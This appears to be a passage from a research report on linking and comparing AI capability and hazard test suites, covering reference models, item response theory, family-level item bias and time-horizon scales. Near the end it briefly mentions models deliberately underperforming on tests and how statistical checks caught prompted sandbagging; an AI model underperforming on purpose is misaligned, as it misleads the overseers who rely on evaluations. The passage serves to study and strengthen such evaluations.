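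The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Some evidence supports this, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares model rankings on 17 benchmarks and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Some of the remaining differences follow a pattern. After accounting for general capability, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude models, that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images,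 Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

A Claude model would therefore be a poor choice as the only reference model linking a coding suite to a vision suite. It would make the vision suite look too hard, and any model tested only on that suite would look too capable. Hazard tests may have several dimensions of their own. Epoch also cautions that a highly specialised model can score low on the Index even if it is very capable in its field. A model built for biology could have a modest general score and still be dangerous, so a general index can't replace one based on hazard tests.

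### Repeated benchmarks and missing scores

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, address the weighting problem in a larger collection of scores. They gathered 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering only 10.3% of the possible combinations. An official who has to rely on what developers choose to publish is in a similar position.

Lin and Lin's method fits a curve for each benchmark, as the Index does, but gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. If a benchmark appears five times under the same description, each copy gets about a fifth of the normal weight. They tested this on eight benchmarks, each time adding four exact copies of one benchmark and recalculating the rankings. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with the new weights.

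The benefit disappeared when only a quarter of the models with a score for the original also had scores for the copies. Models moved by an average of 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal ones. If a model had a score for the original but not for the copies, that benchmark counted for only a fifth of its intended weight, because the other four-fifths was assigned to the missing scores. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it had taken, which reduced the average movement to 0.15 places.

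The new weights made rankings more stable but hardly changed how well they predicted results on hidden benchmarks. Predictions did improve when Lin and Lin used the full collection of benchmarks instead of ten selected ones, with the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings rising from 0.765 to 0.802. But after they removed 38 benchmarks on which testers' settings conflicted, the gain fell from 0.036 to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant. It is therefore unclear how much extra benchmarks help when testing procedures are comparable.

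### A cybersecurity index that includes private suites

In June 2026 Epoch AI applied the approach to a hazard. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including private suites from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and the security companies Irregular and XBOW. Epoch had only the published scores, but it linked the suites through models that appeared in several organisations' results.

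Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the current version, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to those in the general Index. Epoch fits all the benchmarks together, then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cybersecurity scores alone. The results are scaled to rise at the same pace as the general Index, so they can show that one model is unusually good at hacking, but not whether hacking ability is growing faster than other abilities.

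The first version put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting known software flaws. Most of the benchmarks tested this skill, so the index was a weaker measure of the ability to find new flaws. One benchmark tested defensive work, so being good at defence could slightly raise a model's value.

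This method can handle some differences between suites more easily than changes within a suite. OpenAI counted a success on its simulated networks if any of 16 attempts worked, while most other suites were scored on single attempts. Extra attempts make a suite easier, but the fitted difficulty can account for much of this if every model on that suite gets the same number. OpenAI also changed the set-up of one hacking test between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch treated the old and new results as two benchmarks. For AISI's simulated networks, Epoch used only runs with a budget of 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, whose runs had a lower limit but stopped improving well before reaching it.

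Epoch also had to correct for tasks that no model could solve. ExploitGym estimated that only 60% to 70% of its software flaws allowed the required attack, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. Without this correction, a model that solved every possible task would score well below the maximum.

Booz Allen, a US consultancy, runs its own tests on each model in its *Cyber Weapon Index*, so it doesn't have to link results from different tests. The index averages two scores, one for finding flaws in software and one for progress through a simulated attack. This allows a direct comparison of the models it tests, but doesn't show how hard any developer's private suite is.

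Epoch's documentation describes indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, but none for chemical or biological weapons. To link their private biological test suites, developers would have to run some of the same models on them.

### What a hazard reference model needs

One reference model isn't enough to tell whether two suites have the same slope. Suppose a second reference model, S, scores 88% on both suite A and suite B. On A, which has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, S's ability is 2 and R's is 0. On B, the two models are three logits apart, because R scored 27%. B's slope must therefore be 1.5 and its difficulty 0.67, so Y's score of 73% corresponds to an ability of 1.33. The estimate from R alone, which assumed a slope of 1, was 2. Linking the suites therefore requires at least two reference models with different abilities, and more would show whether the curve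 fits.

Reference models are most useful when their scores are well away from 0% and 100%. On a suite of 100 tasks, solving two instead of one raises a model's log-odds by 0.7, while solving 51 instead of 50 raises them by 0.04. A reference model that solves almost nothing therefore gives a very uncertain link, and one that solves nothing shows only that the suite is hard. Epoch includes a model in its general Index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Suites for advanced models are hard, so at least some reference models must be close to the frontier.

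Testers need a version of R trained not to refuse, and everyone has to use the same version. If R refuses half of its attempts on suite B but none on suite A, its score on B falls from 27% to about 13%. B then looks 1.9 logits harder than A instead of 1, so the link overstates Y's ability by about 0.9 logits.

R should run on each suite with the same tools and budget that the suite's developer gave its own model, so that the difficulty estimate includes the effect of those settings. This adjustment fails if the models benefit from the settings by different amounts. AISI found that newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. If suite B's budget raises Y's log-odds by one but does nothing for an older R, Y's ability estimate includes the whole gain.

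A developer that wants its model to look less dangerous could exploit these settings. If it gave R extra help on suite B and raised R's score from 27% to 50%, B would look no harder than A, and Y would look no more capable than X. An outside body should therefore run the reference models or check the records. It could also name some of the reference models only after the developer has finished its suite, so that the developer can't choose tasks that suit them.

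### Open-weight models and company interfaces

A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training. Some developers publish them, while others only let outsiders use a model through an interface on the company's computers. The choice affects almost every requirement:

| Requirement | Open-weight model | Model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer may run it | Usually, if the licence allows | Only with the company's permission |
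| Private tasks stay private | Yes, on the developer's own computers | No, the company receives them |
| The model stays the same | Yes, if everyone keeps the same file | The company can change or withdraw it |
| Refusals can be removed | Anyone with the skill can retrain it | Only the company can provide such a version |
| It is close to the frontier | Often not | More likely |

Mythos Preview shows why the reference model needs to stay the same. Some organisations tested an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while others tested the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, so Epoch had to treat them as separate models. If one developer had used the early version as its reference and another had used the April version under the same name, the second developer's suite would have looked too easy.

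Open weights solve this problem because testers can check that their files are identical, much as blood laboratories measure samples from the same batch. A fixed model also can't learn a suite's tasks from earlier runs, so testers can use it for years. They would still have to agree on the software that runs it.

Open-weight models make weaker references partly because they are often less capable. Epoch also reports some evidence that their developers optimise them more aggressively for benchmarks. A reference model trained on questions like those in a public suite would do unusually well on that suite, making a private suite look too hard by comparison. This matters less if both suites are private.

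Developers could use both kinds of model together. They could run several open-weight models on their own suites to provide a lasting link. For tasks too hard for those models, an outside body could arrange access to a few stronger ones under an agreement that fixes the version, removes refusals and keeps the tasks confidential. As better open-weight models appear, testers could run them alongside the old ones on the same suites, so that the scale continues after the old models' scores fall close to zero.

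## Whether a test measures the same thing in every model family

The calculation with reference models assumed that suite B is one logit harder than suite A for every model. Links that use anchor tasks rely on a similar assumption about each anchor. Both methods work only if the suites measure the same ability, or the same mixture of abilities, and each task is equally hard for equally able models from different families. A family is a group of models with a common developer or ancestor, such as Meta's Llama models. Researchers have checked both conditions on public tests.

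### Eight safety tests and at least two abilities

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports results from eight public safety tests given to up to 192 language models. Five of the tests consist of harmful requests and reward a model for refusing them. The other three cover truthful answers, harm that depends on context, and requests that look harmful but are harmless, which a model should answer.

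The researchers fitted a separate IRT model to each of the eight tests, which gave every AI model eight ability estimates. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 AI models with a valid score on every task. This method looks for a few underlying abilities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between the eight estimates. If all the tests measured one ability, a single factor should explain nearly all the variation between AI models. One factor explained only 47% of it, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

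| Test | What it rewards | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
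| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity program | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for fixed phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Search for fixed phrases | Contextual harm |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so a result on one is a good guide to the other. AdvBench has the same label but falls under a different factor, along with the health test. That factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65, so the two are related but not interchangeable. Do-Not-Answer is a worse match, because its factor has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). A reader who relied on the labels to compare one developer's HarmBench score with another's Do-Not-Answer score would be comparing nearly unrelated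 abilities.

Models that do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, because refusing more requests raises a model's score on the first two and lowers it on the third. Across all eight tests, the average correlation between pairs is only 0.10. An average of the eight scores therefore has no clear meaning, and a model could raise it by refusing more requests of every kind.

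The number of abilities is uncertain. Some statistical criteria favour two factors and others favour three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" robust. They also say the factors' names summarise which tests' scores correlate and are not proven descriptions of what the tests measure.

The groups might also reflect how the tests were scored. Language models scored all four tests in the first group, and a search for fixed phrases scored both tests in the third. Two tests could fall into the same group because their scorers make the same mistakes, such as counting a polite evasion as a refusal. The study can't rule this out because no group includes both scoring methods. A tester could check by scoring the same stored answers with several methods.

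### Fifty-six benchmarks and the effect of format

A larger study suggests that scoring does matter. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capabilities such as reasoning. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators said it measured. They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because the results depended on how models formatted their answers.

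Benchmarks with the same label should rank the models similarly if the labels are reliable. Capability benchmarks generally did, but many pairs of benchmarks that shared a refusal, safety detection or bias label had correlations that were close to zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks task by task. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them, first using one ability score per model for both benchmarks and then using a separate score for each. They measured accuracy as the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of success than an incorrect one. For pairs with the same label, separate scores raised this figure by 0.012 on average for capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 for pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark, which reward opposite behaviour.

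Safety benchmarks with low correlations can still be good, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently, and each benchmark could measure a different part. But whether or not the benchmarks are good, a low correlation means that one can't replace the other.

Some benchmarks probably measure something other than what their names suggest. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score matched those on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks.

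The researchers then examined format by sorting the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three groups: multiple-choice questions, open answers that had to match a key, and open answers that a language model graded. Sharing a format predicted a similar ranking of models about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the effect of sharing a concept disappeared. A multiple-choice version of one refusal test, for example, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests.

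Developers' hazard tests also differ in format, as the versions of ProtocolQA do, so a model's score may partly reflect how well it handles the format.

### Whether capability tests measure one ability

Most of these safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses a request, rather than what it is able to do. Hazard suites test capability, so the weak correlations between safety benchmarks are not evidence that hazard suites measure unrelated abilities.

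Results for capability benchmarks are more encouraging. In the study of 56 benchmarks, a knowledge test and a reasoning test ranked models about as similarly as two knowledge tests did. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) studied 1,000 open-weight models on MMLU, the general knowledge test. They estimated one ability for science, technology and mathematics questions and another for all other subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, which is high enough that a single score describes most models well.

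However, such correlations can be too reassuring about frontier models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks may correlate simply because larger models with more training data do better on all of them. The models in the MMLU study ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, so differences in size could hide differences in particular skills.

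Suppose general ability varies only a fifth as much in a group of frontier models as in that population, while the models' particular strengths vary as much as before. The correlation between the two abilities would then fall from 0.965 to about 0.52. An official who compares the leading models from two developers is in this position, because both models are large and generally capable, and they may differ mainly in their skill at virology or at writing code.

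Even in the full population, a single score didn't fit some models. About five-sixths of the models had two abilities within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in science and mathematics than elsewhere. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and identified a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark. Epoch's data also have a second dimension, on which Claude models stand out. A single score that summarizes a hundred models well may therefore still describe the model under review poorly.

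### Measurement invariance and DIF

Even a test of one ability may relate to that ability differently in different families. Measurement invariance is the condition that it does not. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. In the notation used here, it is:

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

X stands for the answers, F for their probability distribution, θ for ability and g for the group (here, the model family). The equation means that if an analyst already knows a model's ability, also knowing its family doesn't help predict its answers.

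A task has differential item functioning (DIF) if it is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. Suppose one model from family P and one from family Q both have an ability of 1, and a suite has three tasks, each with discrimination a = 1. The second task uses a file format common in P's training data, and the third uses one common in Q's.

| Task | Difficulty for P | Difficulty for Q | P's success rate | Q's success rate |
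|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| Average | | | 65% | 65% |

The second and third tasks each have a DIF of one logit, but in opposite directions, so the average scores are equal. If the developer had left out the third task, P's model would have scored 73% and Q's 62%, although the two models are equally able. DIF in individual tasks can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on which tasks are in the suite.

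DIF can also distort a link between suites. Suppose suite B is one logit harder than suite A for family P, but only half a logit harder for family Q. The reference model R belongs to P, while model Y, which scored 73% on suite B, belongs to Q. The link through R puts Y's ability at 2 on A's scale, but Y would perform on suite A like a model with an ability of 1.5. Its odds of success there would be about 40% lower than the link predicts. The link between the SAT and the ACT also varied between groups of students.

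A check for DIF can find only tasks that are unusual compared with the rest of the test. If all three tasks in the example were one logit harder for Q's model, it would score 50% on each. No task would stand out, and an analyst would conclude that the model had an ability of 0. Wallin and Huang proved that this shift cannot be detected from the answers alone, so detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a study of how much each model helps people in a laboratory.

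There is no good reason to assume that a test measures the same thing in every language model. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 chemistry questions. If extra training raises a model's accuracy in law by ten percentage points, its overall score rises by about 1.3 points. The same improvement in chemistry adds about 0.2 points. Neither increase is much evidence of greater general ability, and companies give their models different extra training.

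Paquin and Jain found many questions with apparent DIF in MMLU. They sorted models into ten bands of overall ability and compared the Llama family with three others within each band. They flagged 30% of questions in the comparison with Yi, 43% with Mixtral and 45% with Solar. But models in the same band can have different strengths, so some questions may have been flagged only because one family is better at the subject.

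### What happens to close rankings

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tests whether DIF changes conclusions about which model is better. It uses five public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, with published answers from thousands of models sorted by name into five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi).

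They first split the people and organisations that had uploaded the models into two halves. They estimated the abilities of each model from one half without using the family labels, then estimated how much easier or harder each task was for each family than those abilities implied. A task's DIF was the gap in these estimates between the family it favoured most and the one it favoured least.

Next, they grouped the tasks by subject and difficulty and kept the lowest-DIF half of each group. They weighted these tasks so that each group counted as much as in the full benchmark. They used this low-DIF test to score models from the other half of the uploaders, then swapped the halves and repeated the process, so that no model was scored on tasks selected using its own uploader's models.

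Finally, they took pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point of each other and counted how often the low-DIF test reversed their order.

Any shorter test will reverse some close pairs by chance. As a control, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of tasks for each benchmark, with the same weighting and the same number of tasks from each group as the low-DIF test. If the low-DIF test reversed no more pairs than the random sets did, the reversals would be due to the shorter test and not to DIF.

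| Benchmark | Rank correlation, full and low-DIF tests | Close pairs | Reversed by low-DIF tasks | Reversed by random tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

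The overall rankings hardly changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs switching places. Close pairs were much less stable on four of the five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the low-DIF tasks reversed 47% of the close pairs, near the 50% expected by chance.

WinoGrande was the exception, because removing its worst tasks changed the ranking no more than removing tasks at random. It has only 1,267 tasks, far fewer than the others, and random selections already reversed about a third of its close pairs. Its tasks did show differences between model families, and these tended to recur in both halves of the uploaders. As with the three tasks above, differences in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

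Differences between families don't explain all of the excess. On the four affected benchmarks, the low-DIF tasks also reversed close pairs within the same family about 10 percentage points more often than random tasks did, so something else about the low-DIF tasks must explain that part. The increase for pairs from different families was 7 to 18 points larger than the increase for pairs within the same family.

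No family scored higher on the low-DIF tasks than on the full test in every benchmark. Gemma models, for instance, scored about two points higher on MMLU's low-DIF tasks but half a point lower on HellaSwag's. An official therefore couldn't correct for DIF by adding a fixed number of points to one developer's results.

These reversals involve very small differences in ability. Near a score of 73%, one percentage point corresponds to about 0.05 logits, a twentieth of the gap between models X and Y. When Zheng and Yang included pairs up to five points apart, low-DIF tasks reversed 24% of them on MMLU-Pro, while random tasks reversed 4.5%. On HellaSwag, the figures were 7% and 2%. DIF of this size would seldom hide a one-logit difference, but it could change which of two similar models appears to be ahead.

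### Is DIF an error or a difference in skill?

A critic could reply that DIF isn't an error. Models trained on more chemistry will do better on chemistry tasks than their overall ability suggests. Those tasks correctly measure a real strength, and removing them would hide it. That would be a bad mistake in a hazard test, since an official may need to know about an unusual strength in chemistry.

Zheng and Yang tried to separate the two explanations. They described each model with 8 to 128 dimensions, depending on the benchmark, instead of matching models on one overall ability, and counted only the family differences that remained. This should remove most of the effect of a family's general strength in chemistry. They also kept the same mix of subjects in the low-DIF test, so the reversals can't be due to dropping a whole subject.

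The researchers also looked for a pattern in the tasks with high DIF. Two language models compared 250 of these tasks with similar tasks that had low DIF, without being told which were which, and classified their content. No content feature reliably distinguished the two groups. If the family differences came from broad skills, such as reasoning about space and time, this check might have found them. But it could have missed a narrower skill, and the researchers didn't compare the language models' labels with those of human experts.

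The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst adjusts for ability. With a different statistical method, the excess reversals fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard and from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU, but remained significant on the same four benchmarks. The first method may have left in some real differences in skill, and Zheng and Yang accept that neither method removes them all. They don't claim that low-DIF tests are better or that developers should delete high-DIF tasks.

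The critic's argument doesn't justify using a single score, however. If families differ in their skills, the number of tasks of each kind in the suite determines which of two similar models scores higher. A developer that writes more tasks on its model's weak subjects will report a lower score, even if every task is sound. Developers can avoid this by reporting a separate result for each skill that matters to the threat.

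DIF that comes from something irrelevant to the threat calls for a different response. For example, alarming words in a task might cause one family to refuse while another answers. Testers can investigate such cases by experiment, which is much harder with human examinees. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can change the wording or the order of the options and run the same model again, or give several models the same extra training before a test. If rewriting the task in neutral language closes the gap between families, the wording caused it, but if the gap remains in every version, a difference in skill is more likely.

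A benchmark can be useful even if it doesn't measure the same thing in every model family. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge research that found models often keep the same ranking on new versions of a test, even when their scores change. But they add that this stability depends on the models sharing training data, which models from competing developers don't.

### Why these checks are weak for hazard suites

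Checks for DIF need many models, and the studies above had far more than any private hazard suite is likely to have. Zheng and Yang ranked between 204 and 673 models on each benchmark, after choosing one model for each combination of uploader and family.

Suppose a tester runs five models from each of two families on a task. All ten have the same ability, and each attempts the task once with a 50% chance of success. The estimated difference between the families has a standard error of about 1.3 logits, so even a DIF of one logit could not be distinguished from chance variation. With 300 models in each family, the standard error would be about 0.16 logits.

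Repeated attempts give a more precise estimate of how well each of the five models does on the task, but they don't establish whether the result is typical of the family. If the models in a family vary on that task with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the estimated difference between the families still has an error of about 0.3 logits, however many attempts each model makes. In a suite of 33 tasks, a check with a 5% false alarm rate would also flag one or two tasks even if none had DIF.

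Related models provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. The 1,000 models in the MMLU study came from only 50 combinations of base family and size. Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are slightly altered copies of a few base models, and that treating them as independent exaggerates the precision of the results. Successive versions of one company's flagship model may have the same problem.

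Small samples make the estimates for individual tasks unstable too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves of fewer than 100 each and picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench tasks in one half. In the other half, those tasks kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. If a hazard suite had results for only ten models, its task estimates would depend almost entirely on such assumptions.

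A developer that runs its suite only on its own models cannot detect differential item functioning (DIF), because it has no second family to compare. With two families, a tester can see that a task favours one over the other, but not which of them is unusual. Differences in developers' tools and budgets can also look like DIF, unless an outside organisation such as SecureBio runs all the models with the same settings.

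It is also unclear how far the results for open models apply to frontier models. The five families in the reversal experiment are open-weight, and Paquin and Jain say it is an open question whether their own findings extend to closed frontier models. Family may not even be the most important way to group models. On the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues studied, information about who contributed a model explained about 9% of the relevant variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did.

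Deliberate underperformance would also break the assumption. In experiments by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two statistical checks together caught at least 94% of such runs, but the models had been prompted to underperform and had no training in evading detection.

Testers with only a few models can still make a rougher check on the whole link instead of on each task. They can calculate the difficulty gap between the two suites twice, first with reference models from family P and then with reference models from family Q. If P's models make suite B one logit harder than suite A and Q's make it half a logit harder, model Y's ability on A's scale is between 1.5 and 2. Model X has an ability of 1, so Y is ahead on either estimate. If X's ability were 1.7, the order would depend on which reference family was used, and the tester should report that the comparison is unresolved.

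## Human working time and expert percentiles as a common scale

Two developers with private test suites can compare their models by using human performance as a common scale. Each developer hires skilled people to attempt its own suite and reports its model's result relative to theirs. The developers don't need to share tasks or run the same reference models. The comparison is sound if both groups of people are equally skilled, and if tasks that are harder for people are harder for models to the same degree.

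METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known scale of this kind, the time horizon, in 2025. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. These people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

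The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the IRT formula with ln h as the ability, ln t as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. In ordinary IRT, difficulties are estimated from the test-takers' own answers, so they apply only within one suite. Here they come from human working times, so two suites could share a scale even if no model has taken both.

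When t equals h, P is one half. The horizon at any other success rate p is:

h(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.6. At 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. Two testers could correctly report horizons of 12 hours and 71 minutes for the same model if they used different success rates.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a large difference in hours can reflect a modest difference in ability. With β = 0.6, doubling the horizon corresponds to an ability gain of 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.4 logits. The one-logit gap between models X and Y would make Y's horizon about five times as long as X's.

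A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, when it had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A suite with a few more tasks of one of these kinds would have given it a different horizon, even if all the tasks were the same length.

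### How closely human time tracks difficulty for AI

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He estimated the shape of this relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The resulting curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons in the flat stretch are also unstable, because a small change in a model's success rate moves its horizon by many minutes.

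In other fields, human working time can be an even weaker guide to how difficult a task is for models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Human time was a good guide to difficulty in competitive programming, but video length hardly affected models' success on video-understanding tests, perhaps because a question about an hour of film can be as simple as one about a minute. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

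That rule is a reason to be cautious about one result on office work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes an MIT study in which workers made 17,000 evaluations of AI performance on text-based tasks from their jobs. By the third quarter of 2025, frontier models succeeded on 50% of week-long tasks and 70% of one-hour tasks. If a week is 40 working hours, the odds of failure rose by a factor of only about 1.17 for each doubling of task length, which is below METR's limit. When the curve is this flat, small differences in scoring can change the horizon a lot. If the workers had been slightly stricter, so that success on the week-long tasks fell from 50% to 47%, the 50% horizon would have dropped from 40 hours to about 24.

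Some tasks take people a long time mainly because people read slowly. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how well models do when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. In one of its benchmarks, a model only has to read and judge records of AI agents' actions, which take people 50 to 270 minutes to check. Models did well on these tasks while failing others that people finish much sooner. The paper estimated GPT-5.5's 50% horizon at about three minutes, but the interval ran from 0.8 to 62 minutes, partly because of such tasks. Similarly, a biological suite based on searching the scientific literature might give a model a much longer horizon than one based on troubleshooting experiments, even if the human times for both were perfectly accurate.

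### Software and hacking horizons for the same models

AISI and Lyptus Research have both applied METR's method to hacking. Lyptus's founder, Peters, describes it in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* as a not-for-profit AI safety group based in Australia. The table compares the two groups' methods with METR's and gives horizons for two of Anthropic's models.

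| | METR | AISI | Lyptus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Software engineering, machine learning and some hacking | Hacking | Hacking |
| Tokens per attempt | Enough for scores to level off | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Source of task lengths | Mostly timed contractors, but estimates for most of the longest tasks | Timed experts for over a third, estimates for the rest | Estimates calibrated by ten security professionals |
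| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes at 50% | 16 minutes at 80% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours at 50% | – | 3.2 hours at 50% |

AISI's 16-minute horizon for Sonnet 4.5 may be consistent with METR's 122 minutes, because AISI reports horizons at 80% success and METR's figure is for 50%. If β is between 0.6 and 0.9, METR's figure corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 12 to 26 minutes, a range that includes AISI's result.

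Both figures for Opus 4.6 are for 50% success, and METR's is almost four times as long. With β = 0.6, that is a difference of about 0.8 logits. The difference could come from the token limit, the field, the people or the estimated times.

The token limit could account for most of the difference. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when Lyptus raised the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The same proportional increase would take Opus 4.6 from 3.2 to about 10.8 hours, close to METR's figure. But AISI's study of computing budgets found that some models gain more than others from a larger budget, so the estimate for Opus 4.6 is only a guess.

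AISI deliberately keeps its limit low. It explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that their horizons are impossible to calculate. A constant limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it understates what they can do. An attacker with more money could exceed the limit.

The field that tasks come from also affects the horizon, although METR's suite already contains some hacking tasks. Opus 4.6 did especially well on the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks that involve making something run faster or score higher. METR traced almost all of the model's advantage over its predecessor on METR's public tasks to these five. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the tasks, and METR found the high scores credible because Opus 4.6 is good at this type of work in general. When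 METR left out all the public tasks, including those from RE-Bench, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is only a little more than twice the horizon Lyptus found.

Differences between fields can be far larger than that. METR's study of nine benchmarks found that time horizons on visual computer use, where a model operates a computer through its screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. One possible cause was poor tools, since inaccurate mouse clicks featured in 75% of failures on one of these benchmarks, according to its creators. A single time horizon for a model is therefore as incomplete as a single score for virology and chemistry would be.

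A scale based on human working time depends on whose time is measured. In mid-2025, before he founded Lyptus, Peters made a first estimate of hacking horizons. As he recalls in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), the best models had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes, while METR's figure for o3, a leading model of the time, was 94 minutes. Some of his task lengths came from hacking competitions, which recorded the time of the first team to solve each problem. In a reply to a reader of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for the gap. If every task were timed using a team four times as fast as a typical professional, each model's horizon would be a quarter as long as it would be using the professional's times.

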